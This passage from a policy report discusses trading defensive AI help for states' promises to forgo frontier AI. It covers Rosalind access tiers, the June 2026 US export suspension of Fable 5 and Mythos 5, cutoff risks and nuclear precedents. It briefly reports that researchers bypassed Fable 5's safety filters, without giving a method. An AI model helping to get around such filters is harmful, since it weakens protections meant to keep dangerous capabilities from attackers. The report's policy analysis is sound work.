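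Restricting the data needed for retraining might help. Jaime Yassif of NTI proposes tiered access to the very large biological datasets that laboratories will produce, with more protection for riskier data. Yassif acknowledges that nobody yet knows how broad the restrictions would have to be. They would also come too late for sequences already public, so they would do more to limit future models than to secure Evo 2.

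### Who can use Rosalind

OpenAI offers the most prominent hosted service for biological defence. It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, in April 2026. In May it added Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers free use of the model to build defensive tools. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, non-profits, small and medium-sized companies and government-affiliated teams. Applicants must explain how they will make their results available to others, and OpenAI favours those with a clear plan.

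Foreign governments can qualify for access but have no right to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* opens the developer programme to qualified applicants worldwide. A separate government route covers "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved public health or biodefence missions, but the announcement does not define "allied". A public health institute in a state that forgoes frontier AI and is not a US ally could probably apply to the developer programme, but it is less clear whether its ministry could use the government route.

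The entry requirements may exclude more poor states than the question of alliances does. In *Request access*, the application page for the model's research preview, OpenAI asked for controls against insider misuse, a named person responsible for safety, and security good enough for a large company. These are sensible conditions for a model that can assist with laboratory work. A national laboratory with 20 scientists and no security staff would need help to meet them, and a supplier that wanted to reward states for forgoing frontier AI could pay for that help.

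In September, OpenAI widened access and said that all eligible organisations would keep getting the newest Rosalind models (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*). The rules in force in November are narrower. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier, for everyday scientific work, uses an older model with closer monitoring. The Research tier includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. A separate plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities.

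A state without access to the specialised model might not lose much. In OpenAI's tests, the version of GPT-Rosalind based on GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% on help with laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for the general model. In genomics, the scores were 21.6% and 20.4%. But the general model may refuse more biological questions, and the gap could be larger for GPT-6 Rosalind.

Laboratory help can also serve both protection and weapons development, because a scientist whose vaccine experiment has failed needs much the same advice as someone struggling to make a biological weapon. OpenAI presents better troubleshooting of experiments as an advantage of Rosalind, while OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists troubleshooting tests among its assessments of biological risk.

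OpenAI excludes dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful), using the definition in an American executive order or its successors. A state that forgoes frontier AI may agree with that exclusion but object that a foreign president could change the definition for its scientists. A treaty could set its own definition and require both sides to agree on changes.

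### Poorer states and finished countermeasures

Restricted access could leave poorer states permanently behind. Their scientists would have less practice with the best tools, and researchers elsewhere would choose which diseases to study. A foreign company might never prioritise a disease that mainly affects one poor region. This objection is stronger for a state that has promised not to develop frontier AI, because it cannot respond to exclusion by building its own frontier model.

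The reply is that health depends on tests, medicines and vaccines, and a supplier can share all of these without sharing the model that helped to design them. OpenAI has given CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind for work on epidemic vaccines. If that work succeeds, clinics in a restraining state will need no AI to give the vaccines. Restraining states also need no AI to use an alert that a new pathogen is spreading. OpenAI's rules allow an approved laboratory to share its results with outsiders, but forbid it to offer them the model.

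For the riskiest uses, the reply is convincing. A poor state gains little from holding a model that predicts dangerous variants if it lacks the laboratories to test the predictions or the factories to act on them, and theft of the model would endanger everyone. But the reply depends on the finished products arriving. In a pandemic every government wants the first doses, and Wiaterek and Snoeij observed that poorer countries have often supplied genetic resources for research without receiving the resulting benefits.

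States have tried to write a firmer promise. Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which its members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give the organisation rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that. The members left the detailed terms to an annex that they still had to negotiate.

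A share of this size would protect a small country slowly. Suppose ten manufacturers each make 50 million doses a month and give 20% to the organisation, which divides them by population among countries totalling four billion people. A country of five million would receive 125,000 doses a month and need 40 months to give everyone one dose. A restraining state could reasonably ask for a separate allotment in return for its promise, enough to cover health workers and older people within the first few months.

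The state could also ask for some vaccine production on its own territory. A factory that can switch between vaccines needs trained staff and regular orders between emergencies, but it would be much less useful to an attacker than a model's weights. The supplier could send the factory the design for a particular vaccine once safety tests were complete. The state would depend on the supplier for the design and perhaps for raw materials, but another government could no longer withhold the doses by banning exports.

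Some access to models is still worth providing. Local scientists know which diseases turn up in their clinics, and they need practice to judge a foreign supplier's alert or notice an outbreak that the supplier's system has missed. A detection model they run themselves, access to a hosted service such as Discovery, and money for sequencing machines would give them that practice at fairly low risk.

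## Who can cut off a hosted service, and what happened in June 2026

A laboratory that trains its scientists on a hosted service, or a cyber agency halfway through searching a water utility's code, can lose the service overnight. The company that runs the model can end the service, and so can several other parties, including the company's government, which did so in June 2026.

### Five ways to lose access

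| Who | How | What the recipient would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Closes the account, retires the model, tightens its filters or weakens its answers | A refused login, or poorer answers with no explanation |
| The company's government | Requires an export licence, imposes sanctions or makes an informal request | Loss of service for one country, or for every customer |
| A cloud provider that sells or runs the model | Suspends the customer's cloud account or stops offering the model | Loss of the model and perhaps of files stored in the same account |
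| A court | Orders the company to stop, or to hand over equipment | Probably some warning, since court cases take time |
| A network operator, or a government that controls one | Blocks the service's addresses or disconnects a cable | The service works abroad but not at home |

A weakened service may be harder to deal with than a closed one. Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that Anthropic apologised on 11 June because Fable 5 had limited its answers, without notice, to users whom the company suspected of copying the model. A cyber agency that sends thousands of similar requests might look like such a user, and its analysts could take poor answers as evidence that the code they were checking had no flaws.

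Many customers reach a model through a cloud provider, so their access depends on that provider as well as the developer. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, it could promise customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that access would return as quickly as possible.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary arrangement for new frontier models. Developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's filters, though weaker models could also find the flaws that Fable 5 exposed.

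Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

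The letter took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. It did not ban American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By midnight the company had therefore disabled both models for everyone, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

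On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got the model back, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on release procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. A foreign customer's access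 therefore depends partly on an agreement between an American company and its government that the customer cannot enforce or renegotiate.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The reasons officials gave later differ somewhat. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Ferren mentions another reported reason, that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models.

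According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's conduct, saying it had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's chief executive was hard to reach that day. The sources on both sides are anonymous, so outsiders cannot settle who is right.

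Anthropic objected publicly that the government had shown it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

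The case for acting quickly is stronger than this reply suggests. On 12 June officials had a report that people could get around the filters on a public model released three days earlier. Anthropic considered the model's underlying abilities too dangerous to release. Officials could not know that evening how much the technique would unlock. If it had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, as officials told Fox Business it did, attackers could have collected exploits all weekend, and no later order could have taken those back. The government can reverse a mistaken suspension, and it did so in less than three weeks. A public rule-making process would have taken far longer than that to start protecting anyone.

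But urgency explains only part of the order. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, so a ban based on nationality was poorly matched to the danger. The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the bypass concerned Fable 5's filters. The reported unauthorised access might explain that part. Lutnick could also have told the company what the danger was and still acted the same evening.

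### Export law applied to a login

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

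Lutnick relied on two provisions, analysed in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

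Both provisions are hard to apply to a hosted service. The department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended export controls to model weights, but users of a hosted service receive only answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

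The Harvard Law Review blog points out that the second provision concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner. It adds that the letter named no military intelligence use that the models made possible. Given the models' reported abilities, Mayer Brown does find some public factual basis for a risk involving foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on those grounds.

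The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* notes that if using a model counts too, an export can occur even when the user and the computer are both in the United States. Hosting the service in a state that forgoes frontier AI might not avoid such a rule, since the company would still be giving foreigners access.

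A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. A customer can lose weeks of service before a judge hears a challenge to such an order.

Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications need. This is a serious problem for an exchange with states that forgo frontier AI, because the State Department could spend years negotiating a promise of hosted defences and the Commerce Department could then suspend them in one evening without the State Department's agreement. A treaty would have to bind every department that can stop the service, and Congress might have to change export law to make that commitment hold.

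### Who kept Mythos, and when ENISA got it

Some accounts describe a total shutdown of Mythos, while others say that early users kept access. Both can be true because Mythos had more than one version. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some members of Project Glasswing, including Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, could still use Mythos Preview, the April version. That fits Anthropic's statement that the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cisco and Dragos are both American, though, so their access is weak evidence that a foreign government would have kept the older version.

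The reports about ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, conflict more directly. ENISA had no access for the order to cut off, but some press reports in June counted it among the organisations that had gained access. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) also lists it among the recipients, and Constantin's article says that the order cut it off.

The confusion began after Anthropic met European Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May and told the Commission that weekend that it would admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) accurately said on 1 June that the agency was "set to" get access. An ENISA official then confirmed that the agency did not yet have access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero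 Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides still had to agree on how Europe would keep the access secure.

The order arrived during those talks. ENISA was still due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, as they had arranged before the order. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

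| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Public | Selected partners | An offer, but no access |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | No access |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 American organisations | No access |
| From 1 July | Public | Approved American organisations; Anthropic seeks to add others | Negotiating |
| From 10 September at the latest | Public | Approved partners, now including ENISA | Testing Mythos 5 |

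ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and in September it could not use the newer Mythos 5.1. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also reports that 5.1 remained closed to the agency. The Commission's spokesman confirmed which version ENISA has, but the safeguards on it are less certain. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* says that nobody had disclosed which configuration ENISA was testing.

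The American order can explain only part of the three-month delay, because it stood for 18 days and the talks over the scope of ENISA's access went on for more than two months after Lutnick lifted it. Lifting the order did not automatically restore foreign partners' access, though. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government on when its other partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5. A state that forgoes frontier AI should therefore ask for a date for restoring access as well as a limit on suspensions.

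ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, much sooner than it got Mythos. But a second supplier helps the agency less than it may seem, because both suppliers are under the American government and could restrict foreign customers' access in the same week. In late June, OpenAI was also limiting its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at that government's request.

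### Reactions from allies and critics

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the dangers of relying on American models, according to Ferren, even though Canada belongs to America's closest intelligence alliance. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that the European Commission said such export controls should not discriminate. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" and called for the EU to secure its own AI. The Commission is working with ENISA on a common plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. That platform would help Europe meet suppliers' security conditions, but it would not stop the US government from suspending the models on it.

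Ferren objects that the government promised to use a short lead in AI to repair American and allied systems, then took the tools away from the people doing the repairs. He accepts that some restrictions are necessary but wants the government to decide on them openly and consistently. He thinks allies will not adopt American AI if Washington keeps restricting it without warning. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers also objected publicly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can slow patching and push defenders towards less visible workarounds.

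Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated other models against the same standard, and what would lead it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later told a House committee that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary arrangement. This is discouraging for a foreign government that wants predictable access, because the uncertainty is part of what makes companies cooperate.

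### Three earlier cutoffs

Foreign customers had lost American digital services before, for quite different reasons.

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft has said it never stopped serving the court as a whole but has acknowledged that the sanctioned official was disconnected. Whether the company or the court made that decision remains disputed. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German-backed alternative.

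Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft email and other services in July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff and that it had paid for its licences. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, before the court ruled. An American company had applied European sanctions to a customer in India, so a state that forgoes frontier AI may have to worry about governments other than that of its supplier's home country.

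The cutoff closest to the proposed exchange came in March 2025, when the American government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a service that supplies commercial satellite images, during a wider pause in intelligence sharing. Maxar, which provides many of the images, said the decision was the government's and concerned a government programme. Washington ended the pause within about a week, after talks with Ukraine. How much the pause hurt Ukrainian forces is disputed, since they had other sources of images. But it shows that a supplier may withdraw defensive help from a country under attack to influence its policy.

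In the June 2026 episode, by contrast, no foreign customer was accused of wrongdoing. Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and its own government, so they could not have kept it through good conduct.

### The American government's own fear of its supplier

The American government has itself argued in court that depending on an AI supplier is dangerous. Its dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

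A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August, a court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

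Because of that finding of retaliation, the designation is weak evidence that Anthropic would tamper with a customer's model. Restraining states could still quote the Pentagon's reasoning when they ask for weights, or for limits on when a supplier may change a hosted model. The United States can regulate Anthropic, sue it and search its offices, yet the government's lawyers maintain that the company's continuing influence over a model endangers the state that uses it. A foreign government has none of those powers over the company, and it must also worry about the American government's influence.

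### The day after a cutoff

How much a state loses overnight depends mostly on what it has already installed or copied.

| Method | Still works the next day | Stops at once | Declines over the following months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sharing | Installed patches and downloaded signatures | New alerts, reserved patches and scans on request | Protection against newly found flaws |
| Hosted service | Installed repairs and any reports saved locally | Searches, draft repairs and products that call the model | The share of the country's code that anyone has checked |
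| Model transfer | The model, if it runs entirely on local computers | New versions and any hosted parts of the tool | The model's strength compared with what attackers use |

If output sharing stopped, the recipient would lose protection gradually. The water utility's pumps would stay protected against the overlong message, and public patches for commercial software would keep arriving unless the manufacturers also withdrew. But the contractor's old program would get no further repairs.

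A hosted service fails fastest after a cutoff, and work in progress suffers most. Suppose the cyber agency has found 50 suspected flaws but confirmed only ten when its login stops working. If the list exists only in the supplier's account, the supplier may still hold a record of weaknesses that the agency can no longer see. Saving every report locally each day would prevent this at almost no cost. Without the servers that compare orders with the hazard list, DNA companies would have to decide even sooner whether to hold their orders or ship them unchecked.

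Software that calls a model automatically can also fail where nobody expects it to. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and to check any substitute before relying on it. An agency that had already done this could have switched to Opus 4.8 the same evening, although an order against the whole country would have blocked Opus 4.8 too.

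How long the interruption lasts matters as much as how suddenly it starts. An agency that examines 20 programs a month would fall about 12 behind in 18 days, a backlog it could probably clear. Over the three months that ENISA waited, the same agency would fall 60 behind, while attackers with open-weight models kept searching.

A transferred model keeps working after a cutoff unless its weights are sealed and need a key that the supplier no longer sends. A tool that relies partly on hosted models loses those parts. The recipient's chips will also wear out eventually, and the supplier's government may control the export of replacements. A state that relies on a hosted service could get some of the same protection by keeping a tested open-weight model ready on its own computers. If its analysts had practised with that model, they could resume their search the morning after a cutoff, though the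 model would be about half a year behind the best.

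## Whether the threat of withdrawal makes an agreement stronger or weaker

A recipient that has prepared for a cutoff loses less when one comes, but this also weakens the supplier's threat to withdraw help. The supplier may want that threat because a state that promises to forgo frontier AI could later start a secret project, and stopping the help would be the simplest response. Unlike a single payment, which only gives the state a reason to sign, help that the supplier can withdraw gives it a reason to keep its promise every year.

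The threat of withdrawal may weaken an agreement by giving recipients reason to doubt that the help will last. A state that gives up its own frontier AI development cannot easily restart it, while the help could end because of a trade dispute, a new president or, as in June 2026, a quarrel between a company and its own government. A cautious state might refuse to join, or might sign and keep a secret AI project as insurance.

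The two positions are compatible because they concern withdrawal for different reasons. The threat of losing help after a breach deters breaches, while the risk of losing it for any other reason only makes the help less valuable. We can use a simple model to calculate how much less.

### What joining is worth

Suppose the help is worth b a year to a state, and developing its own frontier AI would be worth f a year after costs. The state discounts the future by a factor d, so if d = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90% of the same benefit today. Each year there is a chance q that the supplier permanently ends the help for reasons unrelated to the state's conduct.

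A state that stays out gets f every year, which is worth f/(1 − d) in total. A state that joins and can never restart its own development gets b this year and in each later year until a cutoff, so joining is worth b/(1 − d(1 − q)).

With b = 10, f = 7 and d = 0.9, staying out is worth 70. Joining is worth 100 if the help is certain to continue, but only 53 if q is 10%. The two options are equal when q is about 4.8%. A 5% chance of losing the help each year therefore makes staying out the better choice, even though the help is worth over 40% more per year than the state's own development.

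If the state can restart at once and at no cost, it falls back on f after a cutoff and has lost nothing by joining. Joining then pays whenever b exceeds f, however unreliable the supplier. Between these extremes, joining pays when

b − f > d × q × (F − R)

where F is the value of uninterrupted development, here 70, and R is the value of whatever the state has left after a cutoff. The left side is the yearly gain from joining and the right side is the expected loss from a cutoff. Fear of a cutoff therefore matters in proportion to what the state cannot rebuild. The table applies this rule to a state that gets nothing while it rebuilds.

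| Time needed to restart development | Share of its value lost | Highest yearly chance of cutoff at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Never possible | 100% | 4.8% |
| 10 years | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5 years | 41% | 11.6% |
| 2 years | 19% | 25% |
| None | 0% | Any |

These figures are probably too generous for frontier AI, because the frontier moves on while a state waits and its researchers may leave for countries that still employ them. But the model assumes a permanent cutoff. In an 18-day suspension, this state would lose about half a unit of help, too little to change its decision unless an attack came during those days.

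A state with poor prospects in AI can accept much more risk. If f is 2 instead of 7, joining is worthwhile at up to a 44% yearly chance of cutoff. Fear of withdrawal is a weak reason for most poor states to refuse, but the supplier also gains less from their promises to forgo frontier AI. The objection matters more for countries like France and Canada, which have AI industries to lose.

The threat to withdraw help is also weaker when the help is unreliable. A state caught breaking its promise loses the future help it would have received, which is worth 100 if that help was secure but 53 if the state already expected a 10% chance of losing it each year. A supplier that suspends help for unrelated reasons therefore reduces its power to punish a breach.

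### The nuclear bargain

Governments have made conditional offers of this kind in nuclear policy for decades. O'Keefe credits President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953 with laying the foundation for later efforts to spread peaceful nuclear energy while limiting nuclear weapons. Help with nuclear energy began before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970.

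*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from GovAI, describes how nuclear non-proliferation became linked to sharing peaceful nuclear technology. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the states that had it, and won changes to the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

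Article IV also ties the right to peaceful nuclear energy to compliance with the treaty's ban on weapons. But it doesn't specify how much help suppliers must give or a procedure for suspending that help, so a recipient cannot show that a supplier owes it a particular delivery.

Scholars disagree about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged civilian nuclear help for a promise to forgo weapons. Swango, a historian cited by Stafford and Trager, objects that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the treaty could not have won wide support without the promise of civilian help. They also cite research by Gibbons, who found that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some states to join after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, when most major suppliers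 began to require membership in non-proliferation agreements.

Nuclear suppliers tightened their conditions further. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that in 1978 the United States began to require inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those from other suppliers. The main group of supplier countries adopted the same condition in 1992. A state that had built reactors under the older rules had to accept the new rules or find another supplier. A state that forgoes frontier AI could face the same problem if its agreement let the supplier add conditions later.

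Some nuclear deals come closer to the proposed exchange because the recipient gives up a whole stage of the technology. Enrichment and reprocessing can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that the leading suppliers stop selling this technology to states that did not have it, but the suppliers could not agree. The Obama administration instead wrote limits into some bilateral agreements. The introduction to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* recounts that the United Arab Emirates accepted a ban on making nuclear fuel in 2009 and that the administration later negotiated the same terms with Taiwan. Both relied on the United States for much more than reactors, so these deals show that such a promise is possible but provide little evidence about whether nuclear help alone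 could persuade a state to make it. A state that cannot make fuel also has to trust its suppliers, and concern about this later led to an international fuel bank.

### Whether civilian help led to weapons programmes

The most serious objection to the nuclear precedent is that civilian nuclear help may have spread the weapons it was meant to prevent. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, had this effect.

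This should worry a supplier of defensive AI, because the states that most want protection are often those under threat. But Fuhrmann's study is a poor test of help given as a reward for restraint. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found very little evidence that non-proliferation explained who received nuclear help. Suppliers gave it largely to strengthen their relationships with particular countries. Many recipients therefore gained skills from suppliers that were not determined to punish misuse.

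Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. According to Miller's summary, Kroenig's research links the spread of nuclear weapons to more sensitive help: enrichment and reprocessing technology, and bomb designs.

Miller's article offers a fuller reply, but it compares countries with and without nuclear power reactors, rather than those with and without cooperation agreements. From 1954 to 2000, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25% for countries without one. If reactors under construction are included, the figures are 0.51% and 0.20%, which better fits the common fear that nuclear power leads to weapons programmes. Once Miller accounts for wealth and industrial capacity, the remaining difference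 is small and could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is thin because these events are rare. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began to pursue a bomb, and the 0.17% figure is based on that one case. Still, between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries, including several in dangerous regions, had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons.

Miller's explanation supports the case for help that a supplier can withdraw. A nuclear power programme attracts inspectors and spies, and it gives the state something to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran such programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The rest had to import them or develop a technology that would arouse suspicion. American officials recognised this leverage as early as 1957.

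Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor, so they could acquire knowledge without coming to depend on anyone's fuel. For AI, this suggests that a supplier gets the worst result if it teaches the skills it wants the recipient to forgo and provides nothing the recipient would miss after a withdrawal. Training the recipient's engineers to improve a general model would come close to that. A steady supply of patches would teach them few of those skills, and the recipient would miss the patches if they stopped.

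The threat of withdrawal also cannot restrain a state that avoids depending on the supplier from the start. Israel built a reactor and a reprocessing plant in secret, without a nuclear power programme, and Iraq later hid much of its enrichment work.

The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea shows what can happen when help arrives late. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for power reactors, which an American-led consortium was to build. Construction of the first reactor began only in 2002 and stopped the next year, amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea restarted its plutonium programme and, in 2006, tested a bomb. Because it had frozen its facilities instead of dismantling them, it had risked little by signing, and the other side had little protection when the deal collapsed.

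### Conditional benefits in AI proposals

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* applies the nuclear idea to AI. States that broke the agreement's safety rules would risk being expelled and so losing access to frontier AI hardware and software. An international body would inspect members, and members would review one another. O'Keefe also expects the most influential states to use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to correct lapses. Recipients might fear this pressure most, because a powerful member could also use it in an unrelated dispute.

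Stafford and Trager model a leader and a laggard racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that would give whoever reached it a large and lasting advantage. The laggard can agree to stop its research in return for the leader passing on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

An agreement in which the laggard leaves the AI race can last because the laggard could still return. Regular payments may not sustain it as well, because the gap grows while the laggard stands still. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the agreement at the start. Stafford and Trager find conditions under which payments do work, but also cases in which only sharing knowledge works.

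The paper also mentions API access as a way to compensate the restraining state. A hosted service would probably have the same weakness as payments, because it would let the state use a model without gaining the knowledge behind it. The state would fall further behind each year, and its threat to resume development would become less believable.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard can decide whether any deal is possible. In one of their examples, both sides cooperate only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three, the leader would rather stop sharing. Most states that might forgo frontier AI are much too far behind for a threat to race to worry a supplier. They would need other leverage, such as a market the supplier wants to sell to, or the supplier's own interest in stopping attacks before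 they spread across borders.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes small, reversible steps that preserve some of the threat of withdrawal. China, for example, might halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. But the essay also warns that a country with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any promise with few consequences, in which case others may refuse to deal with it at all.

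The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes nearly the opposite approach to restarting. A party may leave after 12 months' notice, but during that year it must surrender or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. A cluster counts as large if it has more memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1,280 gigabytes. Either of the two servers that a cyber agency would need to run Kimi K3 would exceed that limit on its own, so a state that left the treaty could lose the machines that ran its defensive model.

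In the joining model, this makes R very small, which should discourage states from signing. The draft compensates by making staying out unattractive. Only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the draft, adds in a separate essay that members could ban imports of AI services from outsiders, whose chips would gradually wear out. To encourage states to join, MIRI suggests offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters and giving poorer members technical assistance.

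Lowering f in this way can persuade a state to join even if the help is unreliable. But a state that signs mainly to escape penalties may try to leave the agreement as soon as it can withstand them.

### Patches, accounts and weights as incentives

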